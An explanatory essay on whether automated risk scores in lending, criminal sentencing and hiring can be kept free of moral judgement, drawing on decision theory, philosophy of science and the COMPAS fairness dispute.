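# Can AI be separated from human moral judgement in lending, sentencing and hiring?

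## What does it mean to separate AI from human moral judgement?

An automated decision system is software that scores or ranks people, or that recommends or makes decisions about them. Banks use these systems to approve and price loans, courts use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, and employers use them to sort job applications. Some apply a short list of fixed rules. Others use statistics or machine learning to derive a formula from past cases.

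Decisions about lending, sentencing and hiring are partly moral. A moral judgement here means a judgement about what a person deserves, whose interests count and how much, or which kind of error is worse. Defenders of automated systems usually propose that the software predict and a person make the moral choice. Many critics reply that the moral choice has already passed to the software. Both sides need to identify where prediction stops and moral choice starts, and the easiest way to look for that point is to follow a single decision from beginning to end.

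### One loan application

Suppose a woman asks a bank for a small loan. The bank first collects data about her. In the United States, the typical file contains a signed application, proof of identity and evidence of financial capacity such as a credit bureau report, according to *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), guidance from the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits. Much of this data consists of proxies, which are recorded variables that stand in for something else. The bank wants to know whether she will repay this loan, so it looks at her record on other loans.

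Software then turns the file into a risk score, a number or category that estimates how likely an outcome is, in this case default. A score is only a position on a scale, so lenders need a table that converts it into a probability. VantageScore (2015), a developer of credit scores, describes such a table, with scores of 830 to 850 at the safe end and 300 to 320 at the risky end. The estimate is useful to the extent that it improves on the base rate, the share of all similar borrowers who default. "Default" also needs a definition, and one of VantageScore's charts uses 90 or more days past due. According to a bulletin from the OCC, the US supervisor of national banks, models that score applications apply "the bank's definition of good and bad accounts".

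Suppose the software puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 0.78. The bank's cut-off, the score at which the treatment of a person changes, is 0.80, so she is refused. Wherever the bank sets the cut-off, it will make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a person wrongly flagged as a likely defaulter, who is refused a loan she would have repaid. A false negative is a person the software wrongly fails to flag, who gets the loan and defaults. A stricter cut-off produces more false positives and fewer false negatives. Using the same cut-off for everybody can also lead the bank to refuse one protected group far more often than another. Lawyers call this disparate impact, which occurs when a rule or tool that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group, whatever the intention.

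Regulators also set such thresholds. *New Definition of Higher-Risk Consumer Loans and Securities… Formerly Known as Subprime* (Davies, 2013) describes FDIC rules that label most consumer mortgages high-risk once the probability of default within 24 months exceeds 20 per cent. The rules classify loans rather than refuse applicants, but default data alone cannot show that 20 per cent is a better threshold than 15 or 25.

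Comparing 0.78 with 0.80 produces a recommendation to refuse. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) notes that each bank weighs scores in its own way and chooses where in the lending process to use them. One bank might therefore reject an applicant with a 0.78 outright, while another might only send the file to an underwriter.

If an underwriter does review the file, she can override the algorithm's recommendation. *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation*, by the compliance firm Asurity, distinguishes low-side overrides, which treat the applicant more favourably than the algorithm did, from high-side overrides, which treat her less favourably. It also quotes the Federal Reserve's examination manual, which lists having "few exceptions" to policy among the signs of strong risk management. That preference is reasonable, because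 an underwriter who waives the rules for people she likes is unfair to other applicants. But a bank that discourages overrides will have reviewers who mostly agree with the software, and an outsider can't easily distinguish their agreement from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

Appeal comes last. The applicant might show that her file contains someone else's missed payment, or ask a person to consider a new job that the credit bureau has not recorded. An appeal can correct her data or reopen her case, but it does not change the 0.80 cutoff.

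The phrase "human oversight" covers three different roles a person can have in this process. A person in the loop must approve or make each decision. A person on the loop watches while the software issues decisions, and steps in when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets the aims and the cut-off and reviews totals, such as approval and default rates, without handling individual cases. One bank can use more than one arrangement. An underwriting guide, *10.7 CREDIT SCORES* (2016), recommends scores partly because they speed up approval for low-risk applicants and leave the underwriter more time for the others. Under a policy like that, the applicant at 0.78 gets a person's attention, while an applicant at 0.97 gets very little of it. The person over the loop, who chose the cut-off of 0.80, has affected both applicants without handling either case.

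### Prediction and payoffs

*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) gives the clearest theoretical version of the separation. It treats recent AI as a technology of prediction, defined as using known information to generate new information. People still have to supply "judgment", which means finding out how good or bad each action would be in each possible situation. In the paper's example of card fraud, a bank approves a transaction it knows is legitimate and refuses one it knows is fraudulent. If the bank is unsure, it also has to know how much it costs to turn away an honest customer and how much it costs to pay a thief, and a forecast of fraud doesn't include either figure.

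A shorter version of the model, from Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, has two actions. The safe action pays S whatever happens. The risky action pays R if the state of the world turns out good and r if it turns out bad, with R > S > r. If p is the probability of the good state, the risky action is worth pR + (1 − p)r on average, and it beats the safe one when

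pR + (1 − p)r > S.

Collecting the terms in p gives p(R − r) > S − r, and so the rule is to take the risk when

p > (S − r)/(R − r).

For a loan, refusing is the safe action and lending is the risky one. If the bank earns 100 when the borrower repays, loses 400 when she defaults, and gets 0 when it refuses, the cut-off probability of repayment is (0 + 400)/(100 + 400) = 0.80. At that probability, the expected gain of 80 cancels the expected loss of 80. Lending to the applicant at 0.78 would lose the bank 10 on average, since 78 − 88 = −10.

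The cut-off also implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Refusing someone who would have repaid costs the bank 100, and lending to someone who defaults costs it 400, so setting the cut-off at 0.80 means treating a bad loan as four times as bad as a mistaken refusal. Anyone who sets a cut-off commits to a ratio like this, even if they never calculate it.

So far the calculation includes only the bank's own gains and losses, and nothing in it looks especially moral. That changes once somebody asks whose gains and losses should count. Default may ruin the borrower as well as costing the bank money, and refusal may push her towards a worse lender. The table adds invented figures for these harms to the borrower, 500 for default and 50 for refusal, and keeps the prediction the same.

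| Whose payoffs count | Repaid (R) | Default (r) | Refused (S) | Cut-off | Applicant at 0.78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank only | 100 | −400 | 0 | 0.80 | Refuse |
| Bank, plus the borrower's harm from default | 100 | −900 | 0 | 0.90 | Refuse |
| Bank, plus the applicant's harm from refusal | 100 | −400 | −50 | 0.70 | Approve |
| Bank, plus both harms | 100 | −900 | −50 | 0.85 | Refuse |

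Concern for the applicant can raise or lower the threshold, depending on which harm one has in mind. The model that separates AI from human moral judgement is most persuasive here, because the estimate stays at 0.78 in every row while the right decision depends on values that are not part of the estimate.

The longer 2019 version shows the dependence more starkly. In it, the decision-maker begins without knowing the payoffs of the risky action and has to spend time working them out. Under Agrawal and colleagues' assumptions, a perfect prediction has no value to someone who never does that work. The risky action looks no better than the safe one when averaged over the payoffs it might have. Learning the true state does not change that average, so the decision-maker chooses the safe action with or without the prediction.

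This sounds artificial for a loan, because every bank knows that default is bad, but less so for a university. In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, Prat (2019) imagines an admissions office with software that forecasts applicants' grades fairly well. The office still has no idea how admitting high scorers affects the university in the long run, which depends on whether its graduates turn out successful, inspiring and ethical. Prat's example also shows how broadly economists use "judgment", which covers commercial guesses, institutional strategy and matters of taste. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's first book on the subject, *Prediction Machines* (2018), illustrates it with how much a person hates carrying an umbrella. Moral judgement is only one part of this, so people can still supply "judgment" without making a moral judgement. For example, a bank can fill in all four numbers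 from its ledgers without asking whether the applicant's losses should count.

Three features of the model make it less reassuring than people tend to find it. The first is that Agrawal and colleagues separate two tasks without requiring a person to be present when the software handles a case. In their account, automation means that people have encoded their judgment in the machine's behaviour beforehand. Self-driving cars, for example, can act because somebody has already worked out what a car should do in each situation. The bank's 0.80 is also judgment encoded in advance. The model therefore fits a person over the loop at least as well as a person in the loop.

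The second problem is limited attention. In the 2018 paper, Agrawal and colleagues consider a person who has formal authority over many kinds of decision and whose judgment gets worse as she monitors more of them. Her best policy is to monitor the kinds where her judgment could matter most and let the prediction settle the rest. They write that the machine has "real authority" over the rest, which includes cases she would have decided better herself. This happens even though nobody in the model is lazy or biased. A sensible underwriter with too many files would have good reasons to hand over part of her authority, and would do so even if her job description stayed the same.

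The third feature is the economists' assumption that only humans could supply judgement. They already saw in 2018 how this might change. Each time a person overrules a recommendation, she creates a data point, and with enough of these, software could learn to predict the overrides. They expected this to be limited by rare events, privacy and workers' unwillingness to train their own replacements. In a 2026 interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, Goldfarb accepts that with enough data a machine can in principle learn to predict judgement, but adds that tastes change and that the data may never suffice. Suppose a lender trained software on its best underwriter's overrides. The software would reproduce her sense of which hardships excuse a missed payment. The lender's choice of her sense over a colleague's is itself a moral judgement, or at least ought to be one.

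The model also takes the definitions of the "good state" and the "bad state" as given, and the 2019 chapter acknowledges at the end that it does not model which measures the prediction should be based on. In the loan example, somebody had to decide that being 90 days late counts as default.

### What "decoupling" means

An underwriter who judged a loan in her head combined her estimate of the risk and her view of which risks were worth running into a single yes or no. In *Power and Prediction* (2022), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that AI separates the two. Once software supplies the estimate, a different person can decide which risks are worth running, in a different place and at an earlier time. The article *From prediction to transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2022) describes this as a shift in power, with decision rights moving to wherever judgment is still needed. In a bank,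 that may mean they move from the branch to a risk committee.

In the Technology Policy Institute's 2022 podcast *Avi Goldfarb on AI and Predictive Analytics*, Goldfarb's favourite case is the water crisis in Flint, Michigan. Two professors built a tool to predict which houses had lead pipes, and about 80 per cent of the pipes the city dug up using its predictions contained lead. Residents whose pipes stayed in the ground complained that this was unfair. Politicians dropped the tool and had crews go street by street, apparently starting with their own voters, though Goldfarb expresses some doubt about that. The success rate fell to about 20 per cent. Residents sued, a judge ordered the city to follow the predictions, and the rate rose to 70 per cent.

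Goldfarb argues that decoupling exposed a bad decision, because everyone could now compare the politicians' choice with the forecast. That seems right, but the residents who complained also had a moral point about equal treatment and about being left to wonder what was in their own water. The forecast showed how much lead would go undiscovered if the city treated streets equally. Whether equal treatment justified missing that lead was a separate question, which was easy to answer in Flint but will often be much harder in lending.

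In *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI*, Katsomitros puts to the economists an objection from psychologists that people interpret predictions through their own perceptions and biases, so judgement can never be fully separated from prediction. Agrawal replies that decoupling the two forces organisations to be explicit about what they value, where before they could leave their objectives muddled. This is a good answer for the committee that sets the cut-off, but it does little for the underwriter, who may read 0.78 as "nearly safe" or as "a fail" depending on how the screen presents it. Only observation can show whether she keeps her valuation separate from the number.

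### Three claims, and what would count against them

Arguments about separation tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

The neutral-score claim is that a score is only a prediction and contains no moral judgement. Vendors and the institutions that use their scores rely on this claim. The underwriting guide quoted earlier, for example, describes credit scores as a quantitative measurement that lets lenders "objectively evaluate" an applicant's record. Showing that a score is often wrong would not refute the claim, because an inaccurate prediction is still a prediction. Evidence would count against the claim if it showed that competent developers, working from the same data and aiming for accuracy, still have to choose between versions of a score that treat people differently, and that the data don't settle the choice. The OCC's remark about the bank's own definition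 of a bad account is a small piece of such evidence.

According to the human-decides claim, the person who receives the score makes the moral judgement. Vendors use this claim to place responsibility with their customers, as Workday does when it states that its customers control hiring. Courts rely on it when they admit a risk score on condition that the judge makes the final decision, and regulators when they ask for a reviewer with real power to change the outcome. Researchers also build it into their frameworks. In *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in judicial decisions, the software predicts from recorded facts such as age and charges, and a human adjudicator always makes the final decision and may weigh other considerations. This identifies who signs the order, but not how much that person contributes to the decision.

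A low rate of overrides would be weak evidence against the claim that humans make the decisions, because a reviewer may think hard about good advice and agree with it. Better evidence would come from giving reviewers recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many they catch, or from comparing near-identical applicants on either side of a cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.8 and applicants scoring 0.79 and 0.81 get very different outcomes after a supposedly independent review, the cut-off largely determines the result. It would also count against the claim if reviewers lacked the time, information or authority to depart from the recommendation, even if they were formally responsible for the decision.

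Critics make the delegation claim, that humans no longer make the moral choice once no person decides the individual case. Goldfarb rejects this, saying in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Power and prediction*, an interview about the second book, that there is "no such thing as a machine decision". He discusses press reports that Amazon's software was firing warehouse workers automatically. He considers the reports largely untrue, but argues that even if they were accurate, somebody at headquarters had chosen to measure productivity, distrusted the local managers and set the threshold for dismissal. In his view, one person's decision had then replaced many people's on a very large scale.

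Evidence against the delegation claim would show that identifiable people chose the target, the payoffs and the cut-off, understood what they were choosing, and could have chosen otherwise. The claim is stronger where no such people can be found, for instance because a bank kept a supplier's default settings and nobody at either company asked how much a wrongful refusal harms the applicant. Goldfarb himself warns in the 2026 interview that an organisation choosing a vendor hands its understanding of "what matters" to that vendor. People may still be making the choice in that case, but not people the applicant could name.

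The claim that a human decides and the claim that the decision is delegated to AI can both be false of the same loan, even though they look like opposites. An underwriter handling forty files an hour may approve whatever the automated screen recommends, while a risk committee made the moral choice two years earlier when it voted on the screen's cut-off.

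## Can a risk score be free of moral judgement?

The neutral-score claim, that a score is only a prediction and contains no moral judgement, resembles a view in the philosophy of science. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes how philosophers reacted to the cultural divisions of the 1930s and 1940s by separating the discovery of a theory from its justification. They held that culture and personality could influence how a scientist came up with a theory, but that only reason and evidence should count in justifying it. Several philosophers of the 1950s and 1960s then noticed that justification involved values too. Their argument about laboratory science applies to risk scores with few changes.

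### Accepting a hypothesis or reporting a probability

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that accepting a hypothesis, which is part of the scientific method itself, requires a value judgement. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Scientists also choose their problems for moral reasons and bring their prejudices to work, but Rudner considered these weaker arguments against neutral science. A defender of neutral science can answer that the choice of problem comes before the research, and that a good scientist resists her prejudices.

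Richard Rudner compared two hypotheses from factory inspection: that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. An inspector should want much better evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill somebody. The same issue arises in statistics. A researcher who tests at the 5 per cent level accepts that, when there is no effect, she will still report one about one time in twenty. Statisticians use 5 per cent largely by custom, and a field where false alarms kill people would have reason to be stricter.

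Rudner anticipated the objection that a scientist can avoid accepting hypotheses by reporting a probability and letting somebody else decide whether it is high enough. He argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, so the scientist must still decide how much evidence is enough to accept that hypothesis.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis takes a value judgement, but argued that scientists should report probabilities and leave acceptance to others. If a laboratory tests a sample from a lot of polio vaccine and finds no live virus, whether the lot is safe enough depends on who will receive it. A physician may want it for children and a vet for pet monkeys, and the vet may be satisfied with a lower probability that the lot is safe. If the laboratory makes one ruling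 for everybody, it may apply the wrong standard to one of them. If it always uses the strictest standard, the vet throws away vaccine that was good enough for his purpose. The laboratory could make a separate ruling for each customer, or it could give both the same probability and let each weigh it against what he could lose.

The strongest version of the claim that a risk score is neutral separates the score from the lender's aims. The software produces a score of 0.78, and the bank applies its own gains and losses to decide what to do with it. A credit union with different aims can apply different gains and losses to the same score. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's model separates prediction from judgment in the same way.

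Jeffrey acknowledged that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes a probability, that it would be hard to practise, and that it looks nothing like ordinary science, where textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws. He answered the regress by denying that scientists should accept hypotheses about probabilities either, then conceded that the difficulties "may be fatal" to the view. In a footnote, he added another difficulty that software developers will recognise. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had treated the probability of a hypothesis, given some evidence, as a matter of logic, but somebody first had to choose the function used to calculate it, and Carnap himself called that choice a practical decision.

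The regress seems to be the weaker half of Rudner's case. A skater can be 80 per cent confident that the ice will hold without first accepting a proposition about her own confidence. Rudner's objection is stronger when she has to tell somebody else how confident she is. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele grants that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She generalises his assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate and appeals to the difference between private and public decisions.

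A developer of risk scores always has to choose whether the form will show a percentage, a range, a rank or a colour, and how much checking is enough before a court sees it. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 15 to 30 per cent, printing only "22" leaves out the range, which a cautious judge might have wanted.

### How far the reply protects a score

Two philosophers have extended the dispute to software. Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, examines value judgements in the design of machine-learning systems, particularly tools that predict reoffending, whose developers have to trade one goal against another. Gabbrielle Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, asks whether even a superhuman engineer, immune to commercial pressure, could build a value-free algorithm for use on real people. She sets aside biased data and careless engineers because a defender of value-free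 algorithms could blame those on society or the company.

Johnson starts from the point that any finite set of past cases fits many different rules about the next case, so the engineer has to prefer some rules to others, perhaps because they are simpler or agree better with earlier findings. Defenders of these preferences call them "epistemic", meaning that they serve truth and not politics. Johnson, following the philosopher Helen Longino, doubts that anyone can separate epistemic preferences from political ones. One of her examples is the sleeping pill Ambien. The US drug regulator approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women, because the trials had ignored average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, research showed that women had been getting nearly twice the dose they should, and many were still impaired when they drove the next morning. The theory that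 one dose suited everyone was simpler because researchers had taken men as the standard case.

A defender of neutrality can fairly reply that the theory in the Ambien case was also false, and that better science corrected it. But making a tool more accurate can also raise moral objections. *Man and machine*, the review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that a tool which ignores gender can overpredict women's reoffending, because women reoffend less than men with the same record. The more accurate tool has to treat men and women differently for the same conduct, and some people will object to that on principle, without disputing the data.

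Johnson's other argument applies Rudner's point to how the software is trained. Training needs a loss function, which is a rule for how heavily to penalise each wrong prediction. Ideally the penalty matches the harm the error does, but that harm has many dimensions. The choice of loss function can change the score itself. Suppose that 78 of 100 similar borrowers repay. If the developer trains the software to minimise the average squared error, it will give them a score of 0.78. If she counts every default four times because defaults are expensive, the score will be 78/(78 + 4 × 22), or about 0.47. Anyone who reads 0.47 as the chance of repayment will be badly misled, because it combines a forecast with a view about the cost of defaults.

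So Jeffrey's reply protects a fairly narrow class of scores. The statement that 22 per cent of people with a certain record, in a certain county, were rearrested within two years is true or false whatever anybody values. A score has the same protection if its developer names the outcome and the population, weights errors equally, and shows that the score is calibrated, meaning that about 22 per cent of people given a 22 per cent risk have the outcome. Johnson considers limiting the value-free ideal in this way, to updating probabilities on a fixed body of evidence. She replies that the problem of separating epistemic from other values may return even there, and that such a restricted ideal would leave machine learning with very little use. The second reply looks stronger, because few deployed scores are bare probabilities.

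*Man and machine* contains much of the evidence for that. The Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool used in many American courts, gives points for nine factors, and its developers seem to have rounded the statistical weights to whole numbers to make scoring easier. Few validation studies report calibration. Most report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffends has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A coin toss would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking would get 1. A review of six pretrial tools found values from 0.64 to 0.73. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability in the tool would make them all wrong without changing the AUC. A good AUC is therefore no evidence that a court has the kind of number Jeffrey had in mind.

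Calibration also leaves lenders to choose what information to use. Suppose one lender estimates repayment from applicants' postcodes and another also uses their payment histories. Both sets of scores can be well calibrated, yet the same applicant might get 0.78 from the first lender and 0.85 from the second. With a cut-off of 0.80, only the second would lend to her. The more detailed score is more accurate here, but that doesn't settle how much of her life a lender should be allowed to inspect to get it.

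### What to predict

A risk score estimates the probability of an event, and somebody has to choose which event. *Man and machine* lists the usual choices in criminal justice as rearrest, a new conviction and failure to appear in court. Courts mostly want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but no database records every crime. The usual proxy is rearrest, which depends on what the police do as well as on what the defendant does.

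Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods 30 of every 100 people released by the court commit a new offence. Police patrol the first heavily and arrest 20 of the 30, while in the second they arrest 10. Software trained on rearrests will put the average risk at 20 per cent in the first neighbourhood and 10 per cent in the second. Both figures are accurate forecasts of rearrest, but they understate reoffending and suggest a difference in conduct that doesn't exist. Training on convictions instead would exclude arrests that didn't lead to a conviction, but the decisions of prosecutors and juries would then affect the score. Training on failure to appear in court would put a defendant who fled the country in the same category as one whose bus didn't come.

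Reoffending also depends partly on what the court does. Solove and Matsumi point out in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that recidivism is not a fixed property of a person. Prison, the other prisoners, education and how people treat the offender after release all affect it, so the court's sentence will change the risk the court is trying to assess. A forecast made before sentencing has to assume some sentence, whether or not anyone states which.

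*Interventions over Predictions* (2017) goes further and argues that the central ethical question about these tools is their purpose, more than their bias or accuracy. A court could use the probability that a defendant will miss her hearing to decide whether to jail her, or to decide whether to send her a text message and pay for a taxi. A court that wants to help her attend would do better to estimate how much a reminder would improve her chance of turning up, because the defendants most likely to miss court may not be the ones whom a reminder helps most. A developer who predicts only risk, and not the effect of help, has already made the tool harder to use for helping people.

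Lenders make a similar choice when they decide whether to predict default or profit. A borrower who pays a late fee every month can earn a lender more than one who always pays on time, so a score for profit may rank the punctual borrower lower even though a score for default would rank her higher. Both scores can be highly accurate, but a lender that switches from predicting default to predicting profit changes what it rewards.

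In hiring, a developer can train software on whom the firm hired before or on how well those people later performed. Training on past hiring decisions teaches the software to imitate earlier recruiters. Training on performance often means relying on managers' ratings instead, and the firm has ratings only for people it hired.

### Data and inputs

That last problem is common. A bank sees defaults only among people it lent to, and a court sees missed hearings only among people it released, so the developer has to make assumptions about how everyone else would have behaved. *Man and machine* criticises validation studies for often paying too little attention to how the recorded outcomes came about. A bank could learn more by lending to a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but some of them would default and suffer for it. The bank has to make a moral judgement about whether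 better data would justify that harm, even if it decides against the experiment.

The choice of inputs raises similar difficulties. The criminal justice tools in the review use age but not race, and Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants. Age is a good predictor, but including it raises the scores of young people generally and of Black defendants on average. Many people also think that an eighteen-year-old is less to blame than a forty-year-old for the same offence and deserves more leniency, while a risk score will usually count her age against her. More data on reoffending would not settle whether a court should give more weight to blame or to risk.

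Solove and Matsumi argue that every scoring system contains value judgements about which elements matter most, and that developers tend to favour what they can easily measure. This criticism fits their example of law school rankings, because a magazine that ranks schools has to decide for itself how much each element should count. It needs adjusting for a tool that predicts rearrest, because the software estimates the weights from past cases, and a large weight on prior arrests means only that prior arrests predict rearrest well. The moral judgement is in the choice of rearrest as the target and the choice of facts given to the software.

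### Categories and cut-offs

Many tools turn the probability into a category before anyone in court sees it. *Man and machine* asks whether a 20, 35 or 45 per cent chance of reoffending should count as high risk, and whether the threshold should be lower for violent crime. It concludes that choosing the threshold is "a normative rather than an empirical matter". Accuracy can't settle the choice, because plain accuracy treats a missed offender and a wrongly flagged defendant as equally bad. If fewer than 5 per cent of defendants reoffend, a tool that never flags anybody looks good on this measure because it is right more than 95 per cent of the time.

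The word "high" also does not show what the developer is comparing. A decile score, like the one COMPAS produces, ranks a defendant against a reference group. Someone in the top tenth is riskier than nine in ten of that group but may still be unlikely to reoffend. The top tenth would receive the highest score even if only 8 per cent of them committed a violent crime within two years.

The loan example gives a cut-off whose moral content anyone can work out. The bank's 0.80 came from a gain of 100 on a repaid loan, a loss of 400 on a default and nothing on a refusal. Now suppose the bank also counts a loss of 60 to every refused applicant who would have repaid. With p as the probability of repayment, refusing costs 60p on average, and so the bank should lend if

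100p − 400(1 − p) > −60p.

Collecting the terms gives 560p > 400, so the cut-off drops to 400/560, or about 0.71. The applicant's predicted chance of repaying is still 0.78, as Jeffrey would insist, and she now gets her loan. Lending to her still loses the bank 10 on average, but refusing her costs 46.8 once her own expected loss counts. The judgement about errors has also changed, since a bad loan is now only 400/160, or 2.5, times as bad as a mistaken refusal.

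His defence assumes, however, that the person who issues the probability leaves the decision to accept a hypothesis to the person who acts on it. A vendor who prints "high risk" on a report has already accepted a hypothesis in Rudner's sense, on behalf of customers whose stakes the vendor may not know. A county that jails people because of the label would want a different threshold from a county that offers them counselling, just as the physician and the vet did. Rudner advised being precise about the value judgements in an inquiry, because people who ignore them still make them, but haphazardly. A vendor could follow this advice by printing the ratio of harms beside each threshold, so that customers could see a ratio such as 4 to 1 and decide whether they agreed with it.

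### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known dispute about a risk score concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool from Northpointe (now Equivant) that estimates the risk of reoffending. The dispute is over which errors the tool makes and about whom. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the following two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had flagged about 45 per cent of Black defendants and about 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among people who did reoffend, it had failed to flag about 48 per cent of white defendants and 28 per cent of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

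Northpointe replied that a flag predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. About 63 per cent of flagged Black defendants went on to reoffend, as did about 59 per cent of flagged white defendants. A judge could therefore draw nearly the same conclusion from a flag whatever the defendant's race. Both sides had calculated correctly from largely the same cases.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used ProPublica's data to study how both could be right. The explanation is an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into flagged and not flagged:

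FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group that reoffends (in the loan example, p was one applicant's chance of repaying). PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags.

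The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. A fraction PPV of all flags are correct, so the number of wrong flags is (1 − PPV)/PPV times the number of correct ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate.

Two hypothetical groups of 1,000 people illustrate the effect. Half of group A reoffends, compared with a fifth of group B. In both groups, 60% of the people the tool flags as high risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and the tool fails to flag 40% of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.4).

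| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Reoffend and flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffend but not flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend but flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Do not reoffend and not flagged | 300 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

In group A, a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who also will not reoffend, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups. The Broward figures follow the same pattern. The base rates there were about 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Using these in the identity, with Northpointe's PPVs and ProPublica's false negative rates, gives false positive rates within about one percentage point of ProPublica's.

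When base rates differ, a tool that makes mistakes cannot equalise all three measures, except in trivial cases such as a tool that flags nobody. A court that wants equal false positive rates therefore has to give something up. It could lower group A's rate to 10 per cent while keeping the PPV at 0.6, but the tool would then flag only 75 of the 500 reoffenders in group A and miss the other 85 per cent. It could keep the false negative rate at 40 per cent and wrongly flag only 50 people in group A, but this would require a tool that better distinguishes reoffenders from others in that group, and a flag would be right 86 per cent of the time in group A and 60 per cent in group B. Or it could raise group B's false positive rate to 40 per cent by wrongly flagging 320 people instead of 80, which helps nobody in group A and seems perverse.

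Each of these options is unfair to different people. A defendant in group A who would have stayed out of trouble can object to the 40 per cent. A future victim can object that 85 per cent of group A's reoffenders are missed. A defendant in group B can object if her flag triggers the same treatment as a flag in group A but rests on weaker evidence. The identity shows that a court can't satisfy all three, but it doesn't settle whose complaint should come first. Choosing between the standards is therefore a moral judgement, in the sense set out at the beginning, about whose interests count and which kind of error is worse.

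Chouldechova also stresses that an instrument free of predictive bias can still have a disparate impact, depending on how and where people use it. If a flag leads to detention, the 200 wrongly flagged people in group A have a serious grievance. If it leads to a place in a voluntary job programme, they may have benefited, and the people with a complaint are those who needed the programme but weren't flagged. This supports the neutral-score claim a little, because the disparity in flags is the same in both cases, but how much it matters, and to whom, depends on what the court does with them.

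### In defence of calibration and a single cut-off

People who side with Northpointe have good replies, the simplest being that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If a score of 7 meant a 60 per cent chance of reoffending in one racial group and 45 per cent in another, a judge would have to know the defendant's race to interpret it.

Defenders also argue that false positive rates are a poor measure of a tool's fairness. Suppose the police begin arresting people in group A for trivial offences, adding 1,000 defendants who pose no risk and whom the tool never flags. The false positive rate in group A falls from 40 per cent (200/500) to about 13 per cent (200/1,500). By ProPublica's measure, the tool has become much fairer to group A, although it treats the original defendants exactly as before and the police have made the new defendants' lives worse.

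A single cut-off can also be justified on the ground that people who present the same risk should get the same treatment. Suppose a court detains people of one race at a 50 per cent risk and people of another at 60 per cent. A defendant at 55 per cent is then jailed or released depending on her race, and she is entitled to ask why. A single cut-off also weighs the harm of wrongful detention against the harm of wrongful release in the same way for everyone, whereas separate cut-offs imply that wrongly detaining someone is worse if she belongs to one group than if she belongs to the other.

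In *Using Algorithms to Address Trade-Offs Inherent in Predicting Recidivism*, Skeem and Lowenkamp argue that these trade-offs come with the task of predicting reoffending, whether a person or an algorithm does it. They used a matched sample of 67,784 Black and white people under federal supervision. The identity supports their argument, since nothing in it refers to software. A judge who relied on instinct would face the same trade-offs, but nobody would have a record of her errors.

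The example of the trivial arrests makes it hard to believe that fairness consists in equal false positive rates. Calibration has limits too. In the two neighbourhoods with unequal policing, the scores were perfectly calibrated for rearrest but assigned one neighbourhood twice the risk for the same conduct. If a lender scores each applicant by the average repayment rate in her postcode, the scores can also be well calibrated, but the lender will refuse careful borrowers in poor areas because their neighbours defaulted. A single cut-off is fair only if equal scores reflect equal risks of the outcome that matters.

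Someone could accept all of Northpointe's reasons and still reject the claim that a risk score is neutral. The principle that people with the same risk deserve the same treatment is a moral principle, and probably a good one. Developers who build a tool to satisfy it are making a defensible moral choice.

### Judgement that nobody can write down

A developer could write down the judgements discussed so far, such as a definition, a list of inputs or a ratio of harms. According to another argument, the most important moral judgements can't be written down, so people should keep making them.

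Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make this argument mainly about military systems, though they expect it to hold elsewhere with some adjustment. They draw on Aristotle and on the philosopher John McDowell, who holds that a person of good character sees what a situation calls for without consulting rules. Practical wisdom, on this view, is the ability to recognise which features of a case matter and to resolve conflicts between them when no formula can. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy combatant whom soldiers may lawfully attack, and still miss a reason to doubt that they should. Its developers can't train it on every feature that might matter.

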